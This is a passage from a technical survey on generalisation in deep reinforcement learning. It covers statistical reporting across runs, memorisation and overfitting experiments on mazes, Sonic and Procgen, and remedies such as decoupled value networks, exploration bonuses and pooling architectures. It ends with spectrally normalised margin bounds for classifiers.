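Two runs of the same algorithm can end with very different policies, because the initial weights and the agent's early experience vary at random. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, a common 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean extends t·s/√n to each side, where t depends on n. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give t as 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. The interval therefore extends 2.5s to each side with three runs and 0.7s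 with ten.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how the width of the interval depends on the number of runs, using 20 runs on each of eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to each side with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. A narrow interval from a few runs can also be due to chance. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the three runs had happened to give similar results.

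Rare failures are especially easy to miss. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5 per cent of runs failed badly, so ten runs would include no failure about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for summarising many games because it needs fewer runs, would discard most such failures. It is better suited to summarising a whole benchmark than to checking whether an algorithm is reliable in one game.

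Agarwal and colleagues re-examined claimed improvements on Procgen, using ten runs per game. They estimated the probability that a run of the newer method beats a run of the older one in a randomly chosen game. For several claims it was only 50 to 70 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no advantage.

Testing many games raises the risk of false positives. With eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. Keshari used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Under this rule the sampled results in BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive, although the average returns were about 3 and 15 times the floor. Under a simpler rule, which requires a difference of two standard errors, both would have counted as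 better than chance. Keshari chose the tests after seeing a first set of results, which protects less against bias than choosing them beforehand.

Patterson et al. and Agarwal et al. prefer reporting confidence intervals to reporting whether a difference is significant, because an interval also shows how large the difference might be. For a generalisation gap, this means calculating the gap for each training run and then finding a confidence interval for the average.

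### When a gap is interpretable

A small gap can mean that nearly everything the agent learned carried over to new levels, or that it learned almost nothing, as with the random policy in the first section. In BossFight, where the maximum score is 13, Keshari's agents scored 1.70 on training levels and 1.36 on new ones after 8 million steps, a gap of only 0.34.

The gap can also grow while performance on new levels improves. In StarPilot the gap was −0.23 after 8 million steps, indistinguishable from zero, and 2.11 in the 25-million-step runs. The return on new levels rose from 18.35 to 27.87, so choosing the agent with the smaller gap would mean choosing the one that does worse on new levels.

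The same problem affects methods designed to shrink the gap. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, compared rules for choosing which of 200 Procgen levels an agent trains on next. The rule that reduced the gap most was designed to keep the network from encoding which level it was playing, but it hurt training performance so much that the smaller gap brought no overall benefit. A rule that favoured levels where the network predicted its returns badly reduced the gap less, but it slightly improved training performance and gave better results on new levels.

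A gap is interpretable when the researcher evaluates one fixed checkpoint on the training and test levels, using the same stated action rule and fixed level draws for both, and has enough runs to estimate the uncertainty. The researcher should choose the statistical tests in advance and report both returns beside the random floor for each set. If both returns are well above the floor, the gap measures how much of the agent's skill failed to carry over to the test levels. If only the training return is well above it, the gap mostly measures how well the agent learned the training levels. If neither is, the gap is not useful for judging generalisation.

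Once those conditions hold, Kirk and colleagues see two good uses for the gap. Users can use it to choose between algorithms that do about equally well on new levels, or to choose an algorithm when they care more about avoiding a large drop after training than about getting the highest expected return.

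## What a policy memorises, and which changes to training reduce it

When an agent plays its training levels well and new ones badly, its network has learned something that holds only on the training levels. Experiments point to four main possibilities. The network may store the solutions to particular levels, or rely on on-screen details that happen to correlate with progress. It may also learn to identify each level while learning to predict returns, or learn good actions for only a narrow range of situations. A change to training that reduces one of these problems may not reduce the others.

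### Maze layouts and action sequences

Agents can memorise levels even when the levels contain nothing else to learn. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed this with small grid mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each maze contains two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 each, and a key that is worth 0.1 and ends the episode, so the maximum score is 2.1. An agent that has not taken the key after 200 steps loses a point.

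Some experiments used training levels with scrambled rewards. The sign of each object's reward flipped with a fixed probability, and the level's seed determined the flips, so a given level always had the same rewards. At a probability of one half, an object's type no longer indicates whether it is good or bad, so an agent can score well only by recognising the level and recalling which of its objects give positive rewards. The test levels kept the normal rewards.

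The table shows results for the simplest maze, an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. Each value is the average over the three agents with the best training scores.

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
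| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels, agents given normal rewards and agents given random rewards both came within 0.1 of a perfect training score, but their test scores differed by 2.1 points. The networks and the training algorithm were the same, so the capacity to memorise does not determine the size of the generalisation gap. A guarantee that depends only on what a network could represent must also hold for random rewards, so it will be pessimistic about normal ones.

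Zhang and colleagues also traced the paths of individual agents, including one trained on only ten mazes with internal walls. In a training maze, this agent collected everything efficiently from the usual starting point, but when they moved the starting point within the same maze, it got stuck in a corner until time ran out. In an unfamiliar maze, it never got away from the corner where it began. They describe such an agent as having memorised a "soft" lookup table, meaning that it reproduces a stored solution and tolerates small deviations from it.

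That tolerance defeats sticky actions, a common check for memorisation that *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced. At each step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with a fixed probability instead of carrying out the new one. A single repeated move is enough to disrupt a fixed sequence of button presses, such as those found by Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence without looking at the screen. Brute once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

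Zhang and colleagues tried two rules for randomly repeating actions, and neither distinguished good agents from overfitted ones. Under the first rule, the game repeats the action the agent proposed one step earlier, which is usually still sensible because the situation has barely changed. A neural network also receives a new observation at every step, so it can correct any error this causes. With a 25 per cent chance of repetition, the agent trained on ten mazes strayed from its route several times but came back and collected both rewards. In one training maze it managed this even at 99 per cent. Under the second rule, the game repeats the action it last carried out. At 99 per cent, this kept every agent almost motionless, including those that played new mazes well.

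Random starting positions disturb the agent more. They revealed memorisation in the agent trained on ten mazes, but not in another trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. The second agent had memorised which objects gave rewards in each maze and had also learned to find its way from anywhere in a maze, so it scored well from any starting point. Its memorisation showed only when it was tested on new levels.

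Random starts and sticky actions did little to prevent overfitting. Starting agents from random positions during training raised test scores a little in the simplest maze, but the agents still fitted random rewards almost perfectly. Adding sticky actions made little further difference.

A suitable network design helped more. Zhang and colleagues compared dense networks, which connect every input to every unit in the next layer, with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. With normal rewards and 100 training levels, the dense networks scored 0.9 on new levels and the convolutional networks scored 1.2. With 1,000 levels, the scores were 1.6 and 2.0. In the normal game an object is worth the same wherever it lies, and a convolutional network has this regularity built in.

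Larger convolutional networks fitted 10,000 levels with random rewards better than the dense networks did (1.6 against 1.3), and after training on 100 normal levels they also scored higher on new ones (1.4 against 0.9). Their advantage on new levels therefore did not come from being less able to memorise.

### On-screen signs of progress

An agent can also rely on a visible feature that correlates with reward on the training levels but is uninformative elsewhere. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, named this observational overfitting and found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game that rewards the agent for moving from left to right through a level. They trained agents on 47 levels until the reward reached 5,000, then tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's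 output, highlighted the timer at the top left of the screen.

The game is deterministic, so on a familiar level the time shown corresponds to a particular stretch of the route. A network can learn which buttons to press at each time without recognising the obstacles. To test this, Song and colleagues hid everything except the scoreboard, which contains the timer. The agent still reached 5,000 in training.

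Their remedy was to cover the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. This raised the mean reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with NatureCNN, the small three-layer network from the CoinRun experiments, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The gains, 8 and 11 per cent, are about two and three times the standard deviation of 40 between runs.

Even without the scoreboard, the agents' reward on new levels was about a quarter of what they had reached in training, so the timer can explain only part of the failure. The comparison is rough because test episodes began at various points within the levels. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards and so track progress too. Song and colleagues later added irrelevant features to simpler tasks on purpose, and a later section covers those experiments.

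Covering the timer works only if someone has noticed it. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that does not require knowing which features are misleading. A network's last convolutional layer outputs a small grid of cells, each summarising a patch of the image. Only during training, the method visits these cells in random order and, with a set probability, swaps each one with a neighbour. All the features in a cell move together, so an enemy is still recognisable but may appear slightly to one side. The reasoning is that the right action seldom depends on the exact position of everything on the screen, whereas a memorised link between background and reward often does.

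On Procgen, agents trained this way generalised better than agents trained with the other regularisation methods that Bertoin and Rachelson compared. They also tested swapping in classification, by training a network on one collection of handwritten digits and testing it on another. Accuracy on the second collection rose from 81.6 per cent without regularisation to 91.2 per cent with swapping. It fell to 77.7 per cent with dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training, and to 65.6 per cent with batch normalisation, another standard method, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread in the current batch. The second collection comes from a different source, so the drop in accuracy between the two collections is not a generalisation gap in the sense used here. The results are still evidence that a method that helps with one kind of new data can reduce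 accuracy on another.

### Level identity in the value estimate

A PPO agent learns a value estimate alongside its policy. The estimate predicts the return from the current situation, and training uses it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In agents that learn from images, the policy and the value estimate usually share most of one network, so features learned for one are available to the other.

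Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing a network between the policy and the value function causes overfitting. They give an example from Procgen's Ninja, where the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal to its right. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. The right action is the same in both, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening therefore has a value of about 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The visible part of the level does not show how long the rest is, so to predict both values correctly the network has to recognise the level, for example by its background. That information can then affect the policy.

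The value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels fit this account. In one Ninja level, they rose almost linearly over the episode, as the true value does, even though single observations do not show how many steps remain. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels of Plunder and Maze. As the number of levels grew, the value estimates became less accurate and the test scores improved. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because more levels make returns harder to memorise and independently give the policy more to learn from.

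Giving the policy and the value estimate separate networks is the obvious remedy, but on its own it makes training much worse. Rewards tell the policy little about which features of an image matter, and the policy's learning signal is noisy. The value estimate supplies a denser signal that helps the shared network learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore replaced it with a different prediction task. In their method, DAAC, the policy network also predicts the advantage,

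A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, so it depends less on the number of steps left. A separate network still learns V, because training needs it to calculate the advantage, but its errors no longer shape the policy's features.

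A second version, IDAAC, adds an adversarial network to the training. This small network takes the policy network's features for two observations from one episode and predicts which observation came first. The policy network learns to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which discourages features that reveal how much of the level remains.

The table gives average scores over all 16 Procgen games after training on 200 levels, as percentages of PPO's score. UCB-DrAC alters the images during training and teaches the network to respond the same way to the altered and original versions.

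| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG did best on training levels but worse than DAAC on new ones, as Raileanu and Fergus would expect, because it still uses value estimates to shape the policy network. IDAAC's lead over DAAC is too small to matter, given a standard deviation of about 6 across runs. Like other averages of ratios to PPO, these may depend heavily on a few games.

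Tests of partial versions of DAAC on four games provide more direct evidence. Agents did worse than full DAAC when they had separate networks but the policy network still predicted value, and when a single network predicted both value and advantage. The benefit seems to require keeping value prediction out of the policy network. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting the advantage generalises better.

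### Situations missing from training

The remedies described so far change what a network learns from its experience. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the experience can be too narrow. Their simplest experiment uses no neural network. During training, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid always starts in the same corner, and the goal is in an adjacent corner. The agent earns 2 for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for each step that doesn't reach it. At test time it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

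The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each cell s. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One, called ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimate but with probability ε picks one at random. The other picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(ln t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that cell, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus, so the agent keeps returning to parts of the grid it knows little about.

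Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the test start, the agent with the bonus reliably took the best route across 100 runs, while the ε-greedy agent did worse and varied widely between runs. Jiang and colleagues used the setting that gave the best test return for each method, so a badly chosen ε does not explain the difference. The ε-greedy agent had spent most of its time along one edge of the grid and had learned little about the rest.

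The training levels never include the test start, so this experiment measures the effect of a changed environment rather than an ordinary generalisation gap. But something similar can happen on held-out levels, where an agent that makes a mistake may end up in a situation it seldom met in training because it had come to make few mistakes on the training levels.

For larger games, Jiang and colleagues needed a substitute for counting visits. Their method, EDE, gives one network several output heads, each of which predicts a distribution of returns for every action. Where experience is scarce, the heads disagree. Each distribution may also be wide for another reason, since similar situations can lead to different returns on different levels and the agent may not know which level it is on. More exploration would not remove that uncertainty. EDE therefore bases its bonus only on disagreement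 between the heads and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + φσ(s, a),

where σ is the disagreement and φ sets the weight. Several copies of the agent collect experience in parallel with different weights, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

On new Procgen levels, EDE's interquartile mean was more than twice that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on, and its median was almost three times as high. It also beat IDAAC on both measures, although the two had similar means. A bonus based on total uncertainty did much worse, which suggests that separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters. The results do not show how much of the gain came from a smaller generalisation gap, because better exploration can also improve play on the training levels. In Crafter, a survival game that creates a new world for every episode, changing only how an existing agent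 explores raised its score from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent. Crafter has no fixed training set, so better learning across many worlds must explain that improvement.

Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, found a related effect when comparing reinforcement learning with imitation. The agents had to walk through a simulated building to a point given by its distance and direction. One learned by trial and error with PPO, and the other learned to copy the shortest routes found by a planning program. The imitator used the same network design as PPO's policy. Both trained in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each.

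On training pairs, the imitator succeeded about 96 per cent of the time and took shorter routes than PPO. On new pairs in the same buildings, PPO reached the goal 96.75 per cent of the time and the imitator did worse. PPO also did better than the imitator in 14 buildings that neither agent had seen.

Song then gave the imitator shortest routes for another 2,000 pairs per building. This nearly closed the gap with PPO on a score that weights each success by how direct the route was, but PPO still reached the goal considerably more often. The imitator always took the shortest route when it succeeded, while PPO sometimes reached the goal by a detour.

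Song's explanation is that PPO combines pieces of earlier routes, including failed ones, into new routes, but the experiments do not test this directly. A simpler possibility is that PPO had practised recovering from its own mistakes, whereas the imitator had seen only perfect routes and had no examples of what to do after leaving one. Unlike the imitator, PPO also received a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal. On both accounts, poor routes in training can be useful later, but the remedies differ. If recovery is what matters, adding imperfect routes to the imitator's examples, as Song recommends, should help even without reinforcement learning.

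Training in four buildings instead of one made both agents better in unfamiliar buildings but worse at new pairs in familiar ones. Song suspects that similar pairs need different routes in different buildings, so what an agent learns in one building interferes with what it learns in another. More varied training can therefore improve one kind of generalisation while worsening another.

### Regularisation on 500 CoinRun levels

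A general method may help even when a researcher does not know what an agent has memorised. Cobbe and colleagues tried several such methods on IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Without any of them, the generalisation gap was about 19 percentage points.

| Method | Change to training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Adds a cost for the sum of the squared weights | Noticeably smaller gap, best at a strength of 10⁻⁴ |
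| Dropout | Switches off a random share of units | Smaller gap, but less effect than the L2 penalty; best at 10 per cent |
| Augmentation | Covers random rectangles of each picture with random colours | Better play on new levels |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales values after each convolutional layer | Better play on new levels |
| Random actions | Overrides the agent's choice with a random action at a set rate | More improvement than any method above |
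| Entropy bonus | Adds reward for spreading probability over several actions | About as much improvement as random actions |

Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using just one. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the three may address similar causes. They had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other methods, and do not know why.

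Agents trained with random actions or the entropy bonus did better than those trained with the L2 penalty, but they trained for 512 million steps rather than 256 million, so longer training may explain part of the difference. The results also come from one game, with three to five runs per setting. Cobbe and colleagues expect less benefit from added randomness in games that are already unpredictable.

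This result is compatible with the maze experiments, where added randomness did little to stop overfitting, because the two studies asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether randomness prevents an agent from memorising levels whose rewards follow no rule, and found that it does not. In CoinRun, there is a general skill to learn. A random action can put the character in front of an obstacle at an unusual distance or speed, and dealing with that is useful practice for new levels. The agent may still be able to memorise its training levels, but it has more chances to learn the general skill too.

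### Network design and image size

A better network can help more than a penalty on an existing one. Replacing the small CoinRun network with IMPALA-CNN raised the test score on 500 levels by about 10 points. A version with more layers and twice as many channels did better still, but Cobbe and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond that size. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that much of the extra capacity was in the wrong part of the network.

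IMPALA-CNN ends its image processing with a grid of features, which it flattens into one long list and feeds to a layer of 256 units. In the standard version for images of 64 by 64 pixels, that layer contains 84 per cent of the network's 626,256 weights. Trumpp and colleagues found by accident that the agent still played well after a programming mistake had removed nearly all the weights in that layer. This led to Impoola, the network described earlier that averages each feature over the whole grid before the final layer.

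When both networks have twice the standard number of channels, Impoola has 409,488 weights and IMPALA-CNN has 1,441,680. Impoola still did better on new levels, and in hard mode it also did better on training levels. The largest gains came in games where the view does not follow the character, so the character can appear anywhere on the screen. A network that flattens its feature maps has separate weights for each position. With Impoola's averaging, something learned in one part of the screen is more likely to apply in another.

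Averaging instead of flattening also makes sharper images practical. Procgen's images are so small that it can be hard to tell which way a fish or an aircraft is facing. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) redrew all 16 games at five sizes, from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, without changing how much of the level was visible. In the network with twice as many channels, flattening requires about 1.05 million weights in the final layer at the standard size and 3.2 million at the largest, while averaging requires 16,384 at every size.

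At the best setting for each network, Impoola scored 28 per cent higher than IMPALA-CNN on levels drawn from the full distribution. IMPALA-CNN gained little from sharper images in easy mode but did benefit in hard mode, where there was more room for improvement. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, where some failures that look like poor generalisation may be partly failures to detect those objects. Sharper images also contain more detail that an agent could memorise, so an improvement was not guaranteed.

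### Remedies that do not rely on smoothness

Many error bounds for classifiers depend on the network's smoothness, measured by its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. If overfitting always came from a lack of smoothness, every successful remedy would work by reducing this constant.

The L2 penalty probably makes the network smoother, since smaller weights magnify differences less. The effect of averaging is less clear. Averaging a feature over N grid cells shrinks any difference between two inputs to at most 1/√N of its size, which is one eighth for an 8 by 8 grid. But the layers before and after can learn larger weights that cancel this, so a network with averaging need not be smoother overall. Batch normalisation can make the network more or less smooth, because dividing a feature by its spread magnifies differences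 when the spread is less than 1 and shrinks them when it is greater.

Augmentation and feature swapping encourage the network to respond less to particular changes, such as a coloured patch or a small shift in position, without requiring it to respond weakly to every change. A policy that has learned to ignore the background may still need to switch abruptly from running to jumping when a saw comes within reach.

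Covering Sonic's timer removes a misleading input but does not limit how sharply the network responds to the rest of the picture. Moving the value estimate to a separate network removes a reason to encode the level's identity, but does not limit that sensitivity either. Random actions and exploration bonuses change which situations the agent learns from. The grid experiment is the clearest case of generalisation improving without such a limit. The agent had a separate table entry for every cell and action, and nothing in its training made neighbouring cells have similar values, yet better exploration was enough for it to play well from a new starting point.

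## How Lipschitz constants bound the error of a classifier

In classification theory, smoothness limits how many meaningfully different functions a network can represent. The argument starts with a single predictor chosen before anyone has seen the data, then accounts for how much looser the error bound becomes when the predictor is chosen afterwards.

### From one predictor to a finite class

The inequality that the first section gave for a fixed policy is known as Hoeffding's inequality. For a classifier chosen in advance, with a loss of 0 or 1 and n independent examples, it takes this form:

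P(|true error − training error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 1.4 percentage points.

A trained predictor needs a different argument, as does a trained policy on its training levels. Suppose that 1,024 predictors each label ten photographs as "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin for each photograph. Each predictor has a true error of 1/2, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one labels all ten correctly. An algorithm that picks such a predictor has a training error of 0 and a generalisation gap of 1/2.

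The union bound covers such choices. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any of N predictors has a gap above ε is at most 2Ne^(−2nε²). With probability at least 1 − δ, all N gaps are therefore at most

√(ln(2N/δ)/2n).

Since this holds for every predictor at once, it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks. The distance grows slowly with N because N enters only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, going from one predictor to a million raises the distance from 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, attributes this slow growth to the reuse of data, because one fixed dataset can be used to score every predictor in the class.

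For neural networks, even the logarithm is too large. If each weight of the standard IMPALA-CNN is a 32-bit number, there are 2 to the power of about 20 million possible networks. The logarithm of N is then 13.9 million, and with 50,000 examples the distance is 11.8, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 1,180 per cent, which is vacuous. The bound is also wasteful, because it counts two networks separately even if they differ only in the last digit of one weight.

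### Random signs and infinite classes

Rademacher complexity replaces the number of predictors with a measure of how flexibly they behave on the sample. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign ε_i of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that best matches the signs, and average over all the tosses:

Rad = E[ max over f of (ε₁f(x₁) + … + ε_n f(x_n)) / n ].

Two examples have only four sign patterns, so the calculation fits in a table. Each entry is the best match the class can achieve.

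| Signs | Only "always +1" | "Always +1" or "always −1" | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| − + | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| − − | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

A class with only one function has complexity 0 because it cannot adapt to noise. For the class of two constant functions, the complexity falls from 1/2 with two examples to 3/8 with four and about 0.08 with a hundred. A class that can produce any pattern has complexity 1 for any number of examples.

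Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, start from a standard bound of this type. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in the class satisfies

true error ≤ average training loss + 2 Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n),

where Rad is now the complexity of the predictors' losses. If a network can fit random labels, it can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers. The best match then has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is + and 0 elsewhere, so Rad is 1/2, and the term 2 Rad alone already equals 1. To get a useful bound, the theory has to distinguish confident answers from narrow ones.

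### Margins and the network's Lipschitz constant

A classifier's margin on an example is the score it gives the correct label minus the highest score it gives any other label. The size of a margin means nothing on its own, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that dividing by the raw margin makes a bound invalid, since rescaling the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small.

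The network's Lipschitz constant K provides a scale for the margin. If an input moves by a distance r, the scores change by at most Kr and the margin by at most 2Kr. An image with margin 10 in a network with K = 50 therefore keeps its label if it moves by less than 10/(2 × 50) = 0.1. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the margin to 100 and K to 500, so the distance is still 0.1.

This distance concerns changes to images the network has already seen. To bound the error on new images, Bartlett and colleagues use a loss that is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin grows to a threshold γ, and stays 0 above it. Two networks whose scores differ by much less than γ on the training images have almost the same losses there, so the proof can treat them as one and replace the infinite class of networks with a finite set, called a cover.

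The size of the cover depends on how errors grow from layer to layer. A small change to the first layer's weights changes its output slightly, and the later layers can magnify that change by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. If the product is large, the cover needs a finer grid of weights and therefore more networks.

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function. The matrix's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If ten layers each have a weight matrix with spectral norm 2, the product of their Lipschitz constants is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

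A network's true Lipschitz constant can be far smaller than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Suppose a network has an even number of layers, each with two units. Odd-numbered layers double the first value and halve the second, and even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has spectral norm 2, but each pair of layers cancels out, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product is therefore only an upper limit on the network's global Lipschitz constant, although *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes it as indicating that constant.

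Taking the norm of the matrices' product would allow for such cancellation, but the resulting limit can be too low. For example, if a network turns a number x into the pair (x, −x), applies ReLU and adds the two results, it computes |x|, even though its two matrices multiply to zero.

### The spectrally normalised bound

In its final published form, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network of a given shape and every γ > 0 at once:

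true error ≤ ê_γ + Õ( ‖X‖₂ R_A ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where the spectral complexity is

R_A = (ρ₁‖A₁‖_σ × … × ρ_L‖A_L‖_σ) × [ Σᵢ (‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The symbols have these meanings:

- ê_γ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ.
- Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors.
- ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all n inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖₂/n = B/√n.
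- L is the number of layers, and W is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input.
- Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is its spectral norm, and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation.
- Mᵢ is a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data, such as zero or the identity.
- ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ. Each row holds the weights leading into one unit.

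The first factor of R_A is the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the second measures how far the weights are from the reference. An earlier preprint used the sum of the absolute values of all the entries instead of the row lengths. That sum is never smaller and can be much larger.

Suppose, for example, that a network has ten layers, each of which multiplies by a 100 by 100 matrix and doubles the length of every vector. The product is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With Mᵢ = 0, each matrix has 100 rows of length 2, so the ratio in the sum is 200/2 = 100, and the second factor is (10 × 100^(2/3))^(3/2) ≈ 3,162. This makes R_A about 3.2 million. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and a margin of 10, the main term is about 1,450 even without the logarithm. Reducing it to 1 would require around 100 billion examples.

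Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result with a simpler proof. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network drawn at random from a learned distribution, and its penalty grows with how far that distribution lies from one fixed in advance. They form the learned distribution by adding zero-mean random noise to the trained weights. If the noise changes the scores by less than γ/4 at least half the time, the guarantee carries over to the trained network itself.

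How much noise the network tolerates depends on its norms. If noise Uᵢ in layer i has a spectral norm of at most ‖Aᵢ‖_σ/L, the output changes by at most

eB (‖A₁‖_σ × … × ‖A_L‖_σ) Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖_σ/‖Aᵢ‖_σ,

where e ≈ 2.718 and B is now the greatest length an input can have. A large product leaves room for only a little noise. The learned distribution is then narrow, which puts it further from the fixed one and raises the penalty. For ReLU networks, this gives

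true error ≤ ê_γ + O( √{ [B²L²W ln(LW) Πᵢ‖Aᵢ‖_σ² Σᵢ(‖Aᵢ‖_F²/‖Aᵢ‖_σ²) + ln(Ln/δ)] / (γ²n) } ),

where Π denotes a product over the layers, ‖Aᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and O hides only a constant. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound is never better than the final one of Bartlett and colleagues, as both groups acknowledge. In the worked example, the two are equal.

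Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their result with bounds of roughly LW/√n, which depend on the number of weights. In the worked example this gives 4.5, which is still vacuous but over 300 times smaller than the norm-based figure. The norm-based bound is tighter only if the product of the layers' norms is small relative to the margin and each weight matrix stretches a few directions much more than the rest.

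Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of the set of all ReLU networks in which the norms of the weight matrices multiply to at most r grows in proportion to r. A tighter bound therefore has to use more information about the network than this product.

The derivation depends on three assumptions. Examples must be independent for Hoeffding's inequality to apply. They must come from a distribution that does not depend on the predictor, so that every predictor in the class can be evaluated on the same dataset. The loss on an example must depend on a single output of the network, so that an error passes through the layers only once. If each example is a whole game level, as in Song and colleagues' Rademacher complexity for policies, only the third assumption fails.

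### How the bounds perform on classifiers

Norm-based bounds are often vacuous for ordinary image classifiers, where all three assumptions hold, so a vacuous bound for a policy is not by itself evidence of a problem specific to reinforcement learning.

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with the real gap, and the first experiments were encouraging. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with correct labels and, separately, with random ones. The product of spectral norms was higher for random labels, where the gap was larger. The product kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth.

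Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied the number of training examples, n, instead. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99 per cent of the training set had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Both spectral bounds therefore rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The bounds scaled better with n when each training update used a larger batch.

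Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence, the technique of bounding the gap for every predictor in a class at once. They construct a case where the technique fails even when the class is restricted to the predictors that the algorithm produces.

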